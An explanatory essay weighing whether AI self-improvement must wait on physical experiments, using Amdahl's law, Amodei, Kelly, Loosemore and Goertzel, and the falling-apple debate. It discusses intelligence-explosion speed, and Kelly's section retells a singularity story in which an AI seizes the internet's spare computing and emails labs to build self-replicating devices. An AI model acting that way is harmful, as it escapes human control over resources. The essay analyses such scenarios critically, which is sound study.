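# Does AI self-improvement have to wait for the physical world, and how fast can feedback over the internet run?

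## What is being asked, and what is a feedback loop made of?

In artificial intelligence, bootstrapping means an AI using its present abilities to gain greater ones. Researchers more often call this recursive self-improvement. If each improvement makes the next one quicker to find, the result could be an intelligence explosion, which is rapidly accelerating growth in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research. The speed of this growth depends partly on how long an AI takes to find out whether a change was an improvement. A computer can check some changes in moments, but others need results from customers, a laboratory or a factory, which can take longer.

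The idea of the intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good declined to guess on what principles the later machines would work, but he thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

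Good's argument treats design as thinking, but somebody usually has to build a design and try it to find out whether it works. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection in 2008. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that AI speeding up AI research could produce faster-than-exponential growth. They add that in finite systems, frictions usually bend such growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point the frictions will start to slow it. Waiting for real-world test results is one possible friction.

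Writers disagree about how much the term should cover. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord includes everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, as well as gains that soon fizzle out. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot learning, requires that a system improve the process by which it improves, and that the improved process then help produce its own next improvement. None of the physical studies in the review has yet isolated a gain of that kind. Ord's broad sense is more useful for a question about speed, since a slow experiment delays a loop whether or not the loop meets the stricter definition.

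### One turn of the loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system acts, observes the result, scores it and changes itself. Luo and colleagues explain their loop with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp, which is a good example for seeing which steps take up the time.

First, the arm's controller turns camera images and joint angles into a motor command. The system then waits while the fingers close and the object lifts or slips. Sensors record the outcome. On a real robot, a person, a hand-written check or a learned detector has to score that outcome, say 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then updates the controller to make higher-scoring actions more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. The new controller is loaded onto the arm, a person or a machine puts the object back where it was, and the cycle starts again.

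A coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs, goes through the same steps without most of the waiting. It edits a program, runs the tests, reads the result and keeps or discards the edit. It starts a fresh process where a robot would need a physical reset, and it can undo a bad change by restoring a stored snapshot. Restoring a robot's earlier software does not mend an object that its gripper crushed, and every attempt wears down the robot and requires supervision as well as computing.

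The scoring step can be unreliable in both settings. An automatic check on a grasp, for example, can miss faults that its sensors don't detect. Training then reinforces the faulty action, and a faster loop reinforces it sooner.

Loop time is the total time taken by the steps in one full cycle. Suppose a cycle consists of one hour of computing and nine hours of waiting for a chemical reaction. An infinitely fast computer would cut the cycle from ten hours to nine, allowing about 11 percent more cycles per week. Nearly all disputes about slow feedback concern how much of the real loop is waiting that faster computing can't shorten, and whether a cleverer experimenter could avoid it.

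Real feedback loops vary enormously in how long they take. In Ord's examples, redesigning a scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in stages) takes seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large bodies of data, takes months. Designing a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, takes decades. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time the self-improvement loop takes to go from one AI to a better successor.

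### Why a short loop is not always a fast learner

Two learners with the same loop time can progress at very different rates, because one may learn more from each cycle or run more cycles side by side. As a rough formula,

rate of learning ≈ (cycles running in parallel × amount learned per cycle) ÷ loop time.

Ord distinguishes the time a feedback loop takes from the gain it brings. The howl from a microphone and loudspeaker illustrates the difference. If they are thirty metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second long, because sound takes that long to travel between them. Turning up the amplifier increases the rise in volume at each step, but the steps come faster only if the microphone is moved closer.

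How much a system learns per cycle depends on the feedback it gets. A bare pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss, and less when the result was predictable. A robot that already succeeds 99 times in 100 gets an average of about 0.08 bits from each further attempt. This is one reason practice stalls. Luo and colleagues describe a robot collecting more of the grasps it already makes well, and report that extra data from autonomous practice often brings modest gains that level off or reverse. A force reading that shows where the object began to slip gives the robot more to learn from than a pass or fail alone. A learner with better sample efficiency also gains more per cycle, because it needs less data to reach a given skill.

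Software's biggest advantage over physical work is in running cycles in parallel. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of a video game, which an AI can attempt potentially billions of times. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. Nobody can buy a billion robot arms to run physical trials on the same scale.

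Extra copies help only if the trials do not depend on one another. A thousand independent one-day trials finish in a day on a thousand workbenches. If each trial needs the result of the one before, they take a thousand days however many benches there are. A step that must wait for the previous result is called a serial step. Even without serial steps, the formula overstates the benefit of adding many workers, because parallel workers end up doing some of the same work. Economists' models of research, which Ord reviews, account for this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles what they achieve.

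### Four places an answer can come from

What sets the wait depends on where the answer comes from. Four sources matter for self-improvement:

- Computation that checks itself. A finished sudoku is the everyday case: the rules alone settle whether the grid is right, and nobody has to look outside the puzzle. Mathematical proofs and many software tests work the same way. The wait is the time it takes to compute.
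- Recorded data, meaning observations that somebody has already made and stored. A gardener wondering when to plant tomatoes can look up forty years of frost dates instead of living through forty springs. The wait is in the past, but the record holds only what somebody thought to measure.
- Live contact over the internet. A shopkeeper lowers a price on a web page in the morning and counts the orders that evening. This is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what follows, whereas reading the day's news is only watching. The message itself travels in a fraction of a second and the customers account for the rest of the delay.
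- Physical experiment. A baker who wants to know whether a longer rise improves the loaf has to let the dough rise.

Simulation fits more than one of these categories. A computer produces the answers, but they are reliable about the real world only as far as somebody has checked the simulator against it.

Recorded data is also less plentiful than it looks. Reed (2026) argues in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* that for most jobs, the text in a training set describes the work but doesn't record the steps of doing it, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Programming is the big exception, because the written code is the work. Reed's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI has already seen everything just because its training set contains so many words, but it applies less to sensor logs, laboratory measurements and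 other records of what actually happened.

### Three questions that people run together

"Does AI need the real world to improve?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether an AI needs the world to get better at AI research, for instance at finding a training method that gets the same ability from less computing. The second is whether an AI needs the world to learn facts and skills about it, such as how a drug behaves in the liver or how to run a warehouse. The third is whether an AI needs the world in order to change it. It plainly does, because even if an AI knows how to build a bridge, the bridge still has to be built.

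The subject here is AI research and learning about the world. Building, manufacturing and selling matter only where they hold up one of those.

Much of the published disagreement comes from failing to distinguish progress in AI research from progress in everything else. Reed criticises many forecasts for this, and cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which full automation of coding leads within a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates the two. In its forecast, a software intelligence explosion comes first, driven by better algorithms and training data while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. During that stage AI would improve very fast at AI research inside a data centre, but perhaps much more slowly at economic tasks far removed from that research. It would gain expertise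 in thousands of particular fields later, from data about those fields.

On that description, both sides agree that skill in most occupations requires data AI companies don't yet have, but they disagree about how long it would take to gather. Forethought argues that automated researchers would invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and that a few months might then be enough to gather the data. Reed replies that learning from fewer examples doesn't help when there is no relevant data, and that much of the data will be created only as AI works in the economy, one step after another.

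They also disagree about AI research itself. Reed doubts that researchers shut in a data centre could tell a good general learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied supply of real problems to try it on. Forethought answers that learning algorithms carry over well even when trained networks do not. For example, the same algorithm mastered both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess is of little use at Go. Forethought adds that the AI would have some real tasks to test against. But chess and Go both have exact rules and certain scores, so success at both is not enough to show that an algorithm would carry over to messy work. Forethought's other example is better. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, and it was later used for sound, images and the control of agents.

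Improving an AI far beyond human level is separate from changing the world. Genewein and colleagues note that such progress would not guarantee a cure for ageing or a restored climate.

### Sandberg's list

In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked the Extropy email list, a discussion group for people interested in the far future of technology, what limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He had been struck by how confident participants were at a workshop on intelligence explosions. Some were sure that self-improvement would outrun society's ability to adapt and leave a single winner, while others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge. Sandberg suggested seven possible limits: the economy's growth rate, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information by experiment or by interaction with an environment, software complexity,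 hardware demand relative to supply, bandwidth, and lightspeed lags. He also asked which of these limit it most and how anyone could find out.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), an article by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, quotes the email in order to rebut it. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that it may be impossible to replace some crucial physical experiments with many shorter ones, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. But they think a cleverer experimenter might avoid some of the waiting, for example by using small, quick tests to learn what researchers now learn by watching a silicon crystal grow. They also argue that research today is short of scientists, since companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They think it would be an odd coincidence if laboratories had reached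 the limit of scientific talent and the physical limit of experimental speed at the same moment.

That argument shows that there is some slack, but not how much. Loosemore and Goertzel want a speed-up of a hundred to a thousand times, and a limit of ten times today's pace would fit their evidence equally well. In their summary, they write that a thousand years of science could arrive in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments did not become a significant factor, but whether it would is the point in dispute. Their answer on software complexity has the same weakness. They say that if the software proves too hard to improve, the AI can develop faster hardware instead, but faster hardware is their leading example of something that requires a laboratory and slow experiments.

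The futurist Peter Bishop was unpersuaded for a different reason. In a reply printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's 2012 book version, he pointed out that the only known case of one intelligence creating another, humans building a thinking machine, would have taken some 50,000 years. He added that Loosemore and Goertzel never say how fast an explosion has to be.

Loosemore and Goertzel are more convincing on bandwidth and lightspeed lags, but only for signals within and between machines. Signals in the brain are slow, and electronics could carry the same kind of processing perhaps a thousand times faster before either limit mattered. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) likewise finds that computation is still far from its physical speed limits. But both limits also apply to the connection between an AI and whatever it is learning from, which Loosemore and Goertzel do not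 discuss. Latency, the delay between sending a signal and receiving the reply, sets a minimum on how soon a distant answer can arrive, and a faster processor does not shorten the distance. Throughput, the amount of data or number of trials handled per unit of time, limits how many answers can arrive together.

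## Why might thinking alone not be enough?

The argument that an AI must wait for the world has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What an AI can do in the world depends on what it knows about the world.
2. It gets that knowledge by observing the world and trying things out.
3. Trials take time, and better thinking does not shorten them.
4. Therefore an AI's abilities can grow only as fast as the world supplies results.

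Some trials clearly take time, but the conclusion follows only if the AI cannot avoid the slow trials, replace them with quick ones or run them all at once.

### Thinkism

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* on his website, The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that clever enough thinking can solve any problem. He was attacking a story about the technological singularity, a predicted moment when self-improving machines push progress beyond anything people can imagine. In the story, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins within a few more hours, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more devices. Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI arriving on 12 February 2045 and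 predicted that not much would happen the next day.

Kelly's reason is that published research does not contain the answers. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading all of it, because biologists have not yet run the experiments that would settle the question. Those experiments take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly thinks simulation helps only partly. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells.

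Kelly makes a good argument against the two-day timetable, but it is less useful for choosing between, say, five years and fifty, because he doesn't estimate how much waiting would remain if thinking took no time. He agrees that AI will speed up science and hopes the gain will be large. His examples are also among the slowest in science, and none involves designing a better AI.

### Knowledge and surroundings

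The computer scientist Bill Hibbard applied the same idea to intelligence in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), crediting Matt Mahoney with the view that intelligence depends on both computing resources and knowledge. Hibbard expected the first human-level AI to need computers that only a few institutions could afford and to use them fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden gain in computing power or efficiency. Any intelligence explosion would then have to come from knowledge, which grows only through interaction with the world. He therefore thought a fast takeoff, meaning a quick jump from human-level AI to something far beyond it, was unlikely. He did not expect a slower takeoff to produce many rival AIs of equal power, since more intelligence brings in more money, which buys more intelligence.

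Hibbard was arguing for open-source AI, and the need for interaction mattered to him because it would make a secret project easier to catch. He repeats the point in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, where he argues that people with bad intentions gain little from published algorithms because their systems really need data about the world, and collecting it would expose them. But a project that is easy to notice can still be fast, and Hibbard doesn't estimate how quickly knowledge can grow. His claim about efficiency is also doubtful, because the winner of a race only has to be more efficient than its rivals and may still be far less efficient than is possible.

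François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library, made a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He denied that anyone could make a mind arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its situation, as if it were a brain in a jar. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and pointed out that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems.

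The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of very capable AI, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply says that no major writer on the subject had claimed that a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. It also says that the theorem covers every conceivable world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future, while in our world the past is some guide.

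MIRI's example is a coin with an unknown bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next flip will be heads, after M heads and N tails, as

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads about a two-thirds chance on the next flip. Someone who always gives heads a 73 percent chance predicts perfectly for coins with that bias and less well for all others. Laplace's rule is more general because it adapts to any bias. This example is a fair answer to Chollet's claim that general intelligence does not exist.

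But it doesn't help a learner that has few flips to learn from. By MIRI's own estimate, the rule takes about a dozen flips to get near the right figure for a 73 percent coin and a couple of hundred to settle around it. After 200 flips the typical error is still about three percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes about 2,000 flips. At one flip a day, that would take five and a half years, however fast the learner thought in between. To save time, the learner would have to stop flipping and examine the coin itself, for instance by measuring where its weight lies.

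MIRI also observes that a person in 1517 would not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a good way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure and temperature are related. MIRI uses the example to illustrate how far a more capable mind might surpass ours. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people today but lacked five centuries of other people's observations, so the example supports Hibbard at least as well as it supports MIRI.

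### What would hold back a country of geniuses?

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly and the people he was criticising. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a country of geniuses in a datacenter, and he lists what might limit it:

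- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on the one before.
- A need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.
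- Constraints from humans, such as the law, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy for each bit erased.

Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output gained by adding more of it while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

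For biology, he thinks it helps a lot. He guesses that AI could increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. His evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and that many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But a list of famous breakthroughs may overstate how often slow thinking causes the delay, because it leaves out the questions that are still open only because the experiment is slow.

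Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in biology in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of it in five to ten, which is at least as fast on average. These views are consistent if there is a fixed delay and many projects run in parallel. For example, if any large advance needs at least four years of successive experiments, and AI otherwise gets through 250 years' worth of today's research every year, 100 years of progress would take 4.4 years and 1,000 would take eight. This requires most of the discoveries to be independent of one another, which Amodei believes they are.

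He expects AI to get around many of the limits over time, for example with laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He also thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. His judgement is about science outside AI, so how quickly the AI itself would improve remains an open question.

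### The arithmetic of waiting

In a podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet makes the point about limits in a general form: no system exists in isolation, so improving one part of it turns another part into the bottleneck. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts numbers on this. It was first a rule about computers, where adding processors speeds up only some of the work, but it applies to any project with a part that does not get faster. If f is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting, and s is the factor by which thinking speeds up, then

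overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s).

A 100-day project with 20 days of waiting and 80 of thinking has f = 0.2. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 20.8 days. The overall speed-up is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8. Even if thinking took no time, the 20 days of waiting would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
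|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A small amount of waiting matters more as thinking gets faster. If thinking becomes ten times faster, cutting the waiting from 1 percent of a project's original time to 0.1 percent hardly shortens the project, but if thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the same cut makes the project more than five times quicker.

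The law's main weakness here is that it treats f as fixed. In the 100-day project, waiting takes up 96 percent of the time once thinking is 100 times faster, so an AI would have a strong reason to shorten the waits next. Halving the waiting time would raise the overall speed-up from 4.8 to 9.3.

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet also argues that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt an explosion, but it is little evidence about f. Progress per scientist could fall because the remaining problems are harder, even if scientists spend no more time waiting than before.

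### Writing code and releasing it

Researchers have measured a large speed-up in one part of software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

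Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (recorded bundles of code changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. Projects rose by only 50 percent, and software releases by 30 percent. For the agents that work alongside a developer, the gains shrink at each stage: 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) and 20 percent more releases.

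The gap between 180 and 30 percent slightly overstates the loss. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software directly. It is fairer to compare 140 percent more commits with 30 percent more releases. Treated as speeds, these correspond to an f of about 0.6 in Amdahl's law, so releases could rise by at most about 65 percent, however fast coding became. This estimate is rough, since commits vary in size and the extra ones may be worth less.

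Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, and they estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for it. Suppose a 1 percent increase in the work arriving at a stage raises that stage's output by θ percent. In their model, if human effort at the stage stays the same, even unlimited incoming work multiplies the output by at most 1/(1 − θ) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1 − θ), the same form as the limit in Amdahl's law. They estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes the ceiling the cube root of 1/(1 − θ). With θ = 0.9, this lowers the ceiling from 10 to about 2.2.

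This waiting is organisational rather than physical, because the code is held up until people review it, test it and decide to release it. Demirer recommends smaller teams and more staff at the end of the process, according to Eastwood. An AI whose code needed no human review would remove some of the delay. The study is therefore good evidence that a large gain in one step can mostly disappear by the end of the process, but not that AI companies face a fixed minimum time.

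Users may add another delay. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find them, and the data don't show which.

### Could a cleverer scientist wait less?

Loosemore and Goertzel give a reason not to treat f as fixed. They argue that science is unlikely to have run out of talent and experimental speed at the same time. If the world had twice as many scientists, they reason, some would discover faster ways to run experiments, and a more intelligent AI should do the same.

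The coincidence is less surprising than it sounds, because a laboratory pays for scientists and equipment out of one budget. If a lack of scientists is holding it up, it hires, and if slow experiments are holding it up, it buys better instruments, until an extra dollar spent on either brings the same return. A well-run laboratory would then be short of both at once. But its experiments would only be the fastest it could afford or had thought of, which may be far slower than physics allows. So Loosemore and Goertzel are probably right that more intelligence would lower f.

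But the waiting would have to shrink enormously to allow the speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times that Loosemore and Goertzel want. In the 100-day project, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish its thinking in about two hours. To finish the whole project 100 times faster, in a single day, it would have to cut the 20 days of waiting to 22 hours. To finish 1,000 times faster, it would have to cut the waiting to less than half an hour. They concede that they have no solid basis for estimating the limits on experiment speed, but they think those limits are very unlikely to prevent a thousandfold speed-up.

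An AI could also run fewer experiments. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If the experiments had to run one after another, this would cut the waiting a hundredfold, even if cells grew no faster. These figures are only illustrative. The reply's historical evidence is the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within about six years. *Think Twice* estimates, by intuition, that innovation ran three to four times faster than in a similar period before the war. That is far less than a hundredfold, and it may still be too high, because engineers had started on radar and jet engines in the 1930s.

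### Where the two sides disagree

Hardly anyone disputes that ability in the world depends on knowledge of it. *Think Twice* argues partly against the premise that this knowledge has to come from new trials. Ancient civilisations had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783, so people may be overlooking a lot in what they already know. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that better thinking can shorten a trial. Amodei agrees with them about many of today's experiments, but believes that some minimum delay will remain.

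Kelly, Hibbard and Chollet dispute their opponents' assumption that an intelligent enough machine can keep improving mainly by thinking. Forethought, whose forecast begins with AI research inside a data centre, questions whether that research has to wait for the outside world. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two other causes of delay, a fixed supply of computing power and training runs that could take months, and finds plausible ways around both.

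## How much can be worked out from data already recorded?

An AI could skip much of the waiting if the answers it needed were already in stored observations that people had failed to interpret. The best-known argument for this is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. It imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. Stars start to brighten or dim, one per second, with each change carrying one bit. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half, and start again ten years later. Physicists conclude that the first batch is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second batch shows the objects moving, the third shows how their speed changes, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. The batches are frames of a video from rather unintelligent aliens,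 whose computer is apparently simulating our universe.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

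### Three frames of an apple

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), agreeing that the first few frames would teach an AI a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the middle of its image shifts further than the edges, and patches of colour vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this an AI could guess that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that it is speeding up. After that, each new frame adds less, because an AI that has seen twenty frames could largely predict the twenty-first.

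But the video contains almost nothing about masses attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Two apples falling side by side without visibly approaching each other look, if anything, like evidence against Newton's law. Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in a laboratory, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

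The apple's fall also has simpler explanations. The ground might push or pull everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

Choosing between Newton and Einstein is harder still. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Relativity changes Newton's predictions at the Earth's surface by roughly one part in a billion, which over two centimetres is less than the width of an atom. The rule for weighing two theories against an observation is

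new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under theory A ÷ chance of it under theory B).

If two theories make an observation equally likely, seeing it doesn't change the odds between them, and neither will a million more frames of the same kind. Yudkowsky accepts this principle in the story, where he notes that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that a bit unrelated to a quantity gives no information about it. A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has over seven million bits, more than the aliens' entire first batch, so the shortage is of relevant bits.

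titotal is attacking a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. titotal takes him to mean that the AI would give Newton's law a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent one after a single frame, while admitting that other readings are possible. Yudkowsky's weaker claim may well be true. The equations of general relativity are short, and Riemann had invented the geometry before Einstein had a use for it. A mind that worked through short sets of equations would eventually write them down without any camera at all. But it would have no reason to rely on them, say to correct a satellite's clock, instead of countless other equations that fit the apple equally well. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass make the same point, because they are computer graphics made without either theory of gravity in the code. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity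 from them would be wrong.

### Mercury and the eclipse

Einstein's case is a better test, because he had far more data than three frames. His theory predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), twice a Newtonian estimate. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues confirmed this during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the wait for this test lasted eight years but blocked no real progress, because the evidence was already available. The wait was actually about three and a half years, since Einstein finished the theory in November 1915. It was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction that was half the right size.

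The earlier evidence was Mercury's orbit. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known this for decades and blamed an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein used the anomaly. In 1907 he had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, the same ambiguity that titotal finds in the apple video. By 1913 he had a draft theory, but it failed to account for Mercury's orbit, which was one reason he abandoned it in 1915. On 18 November that year, he announced that his new equations gave the right orbit. Einstein tested both versions of his theory against data already recorded, so he didn't have to wait for a new observation.

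Physicists disagree about how much such a test is worth. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a commentary by a theoretical physicist, gives more weight to predicting a new result than to explaining a known one. The supplement treats this preference as a crutch for scientists who are prone to hindsight bias and cheating. The supplement is right about Mercury. A theorist can adjust a theory until it fits old data, but Einstein had nothing to adjust, as Science 2.0 acknowledges.

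An AI that searches through millions of theories is more likely than Einstein was to find a wrong one that matches old data by luck. If a wrong theory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching an old measurement, a match is good evidence when only one theory is tested, but among a million wrong theories about a thousand will match. The physicists in Yudkowsky's story guard against this by showing bright students only the first 32 rows of a 256-row picture, letting them form a theory, and testing it on the other 224. This tests a real prediction, even though the stars flickered years earlier. An AI can do the same by setting part of its data aside, but that part is no longer a fair test if the AI keeps revising its theories until one passes.

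Einstein spent about eight years thinking, from 1907 to 1915, and the world then waited three and a half years for the eclipse. If the eclipse was necessary, infinitely fast thinking would have made the whole project only 3.3 times faster. If the existing measurements of Mercury's orbit were enough, there was no such limit, but only because astronomers had already spent generations measuring the planets.

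Zahavy doubts that an AI would have found general relativity from the data. Newton's theory was so accurate that a program built to reduce prediction errors would have had few left to reduce, and it would more likely have added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, than curved space. He thinks today's language models could derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but are structurally incapable of inventing those assumptions. The difficulty is real, but one historical case can't show that a whole class of machines will never be able to invent such assumptions.

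According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this by training an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a similar project by the programmer Hla. A language model was trained on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900, and then on further physics texts. Reinforcement learning then taught it to explain why nineteenth-century physics cannot account for observations such as radioactive decay. This task is much easier than Hassabis's test, because somebody who knew how physics turned out chose the observations for the model.

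### Feedback without taking part

An AI can practise on an archive even if the archive doesn't contain the answer to a particular question. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes this point in reply to Hibbard's argument that knowledge grows only through interaction. He agrees that nobody becomes an expert without feedback, but points out that old records can supply it. A chess student covers up the next move of a grandmaster's game, guesses it and then looks. This lets the student correct a mistake within a minute or so, without an opponent. Chess players spend more time on this than on playing matches, and an AI could do it with a vast number of games at once.

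Sotala extends the idea to social skill. An AI can't simulate people as exactly as it can simulate chess, because the simulation is limited by its current understanding of them. But it can read the first half of an online conversation, predict the reply and check its prediction against the real one. Language models already learn similarly, by predicting the next word of a text. Sotala thinks an AI could also master software security and mathematics mostly without contact with the outside world. He says physics would probably need new experiments. He concludes that the need for interaction would not necessarily slow an AI's learning much, since it could start with the fields that are quickest to master.

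Learning from an archive works only if the archive includes the outcomes. Sotala cites research comparing professions in which experience brings real expertise with those in which it brings little. Weather forecasters do well because they soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts do badly, and nobody ever finds out whether many of their judgements were right. Giving an AI a million old intelligence reports would not supply those missing outcomes. Predicting what an expert did is also different from knowing what would have worked best. For example, a student graded on predicting a grandmaster's moves gets full marks for predicting a blunder.

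How much can be learned from an archive also depends on the learner's sample efficiency (how much it learns from each example), which is easy to confuse with speed. Sotala notes that the versions of the Go program AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total, while its opponent Lee Sedol had been a professional since 1995. But AlphaGo went through millions of games in that time, far more than any person could play. Similarly, language models train on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million by adolescence. Needing so many examples is a serious limitation when each one takes a day in the laboratory, though it hardly matters when another game takes a fraction of a second.

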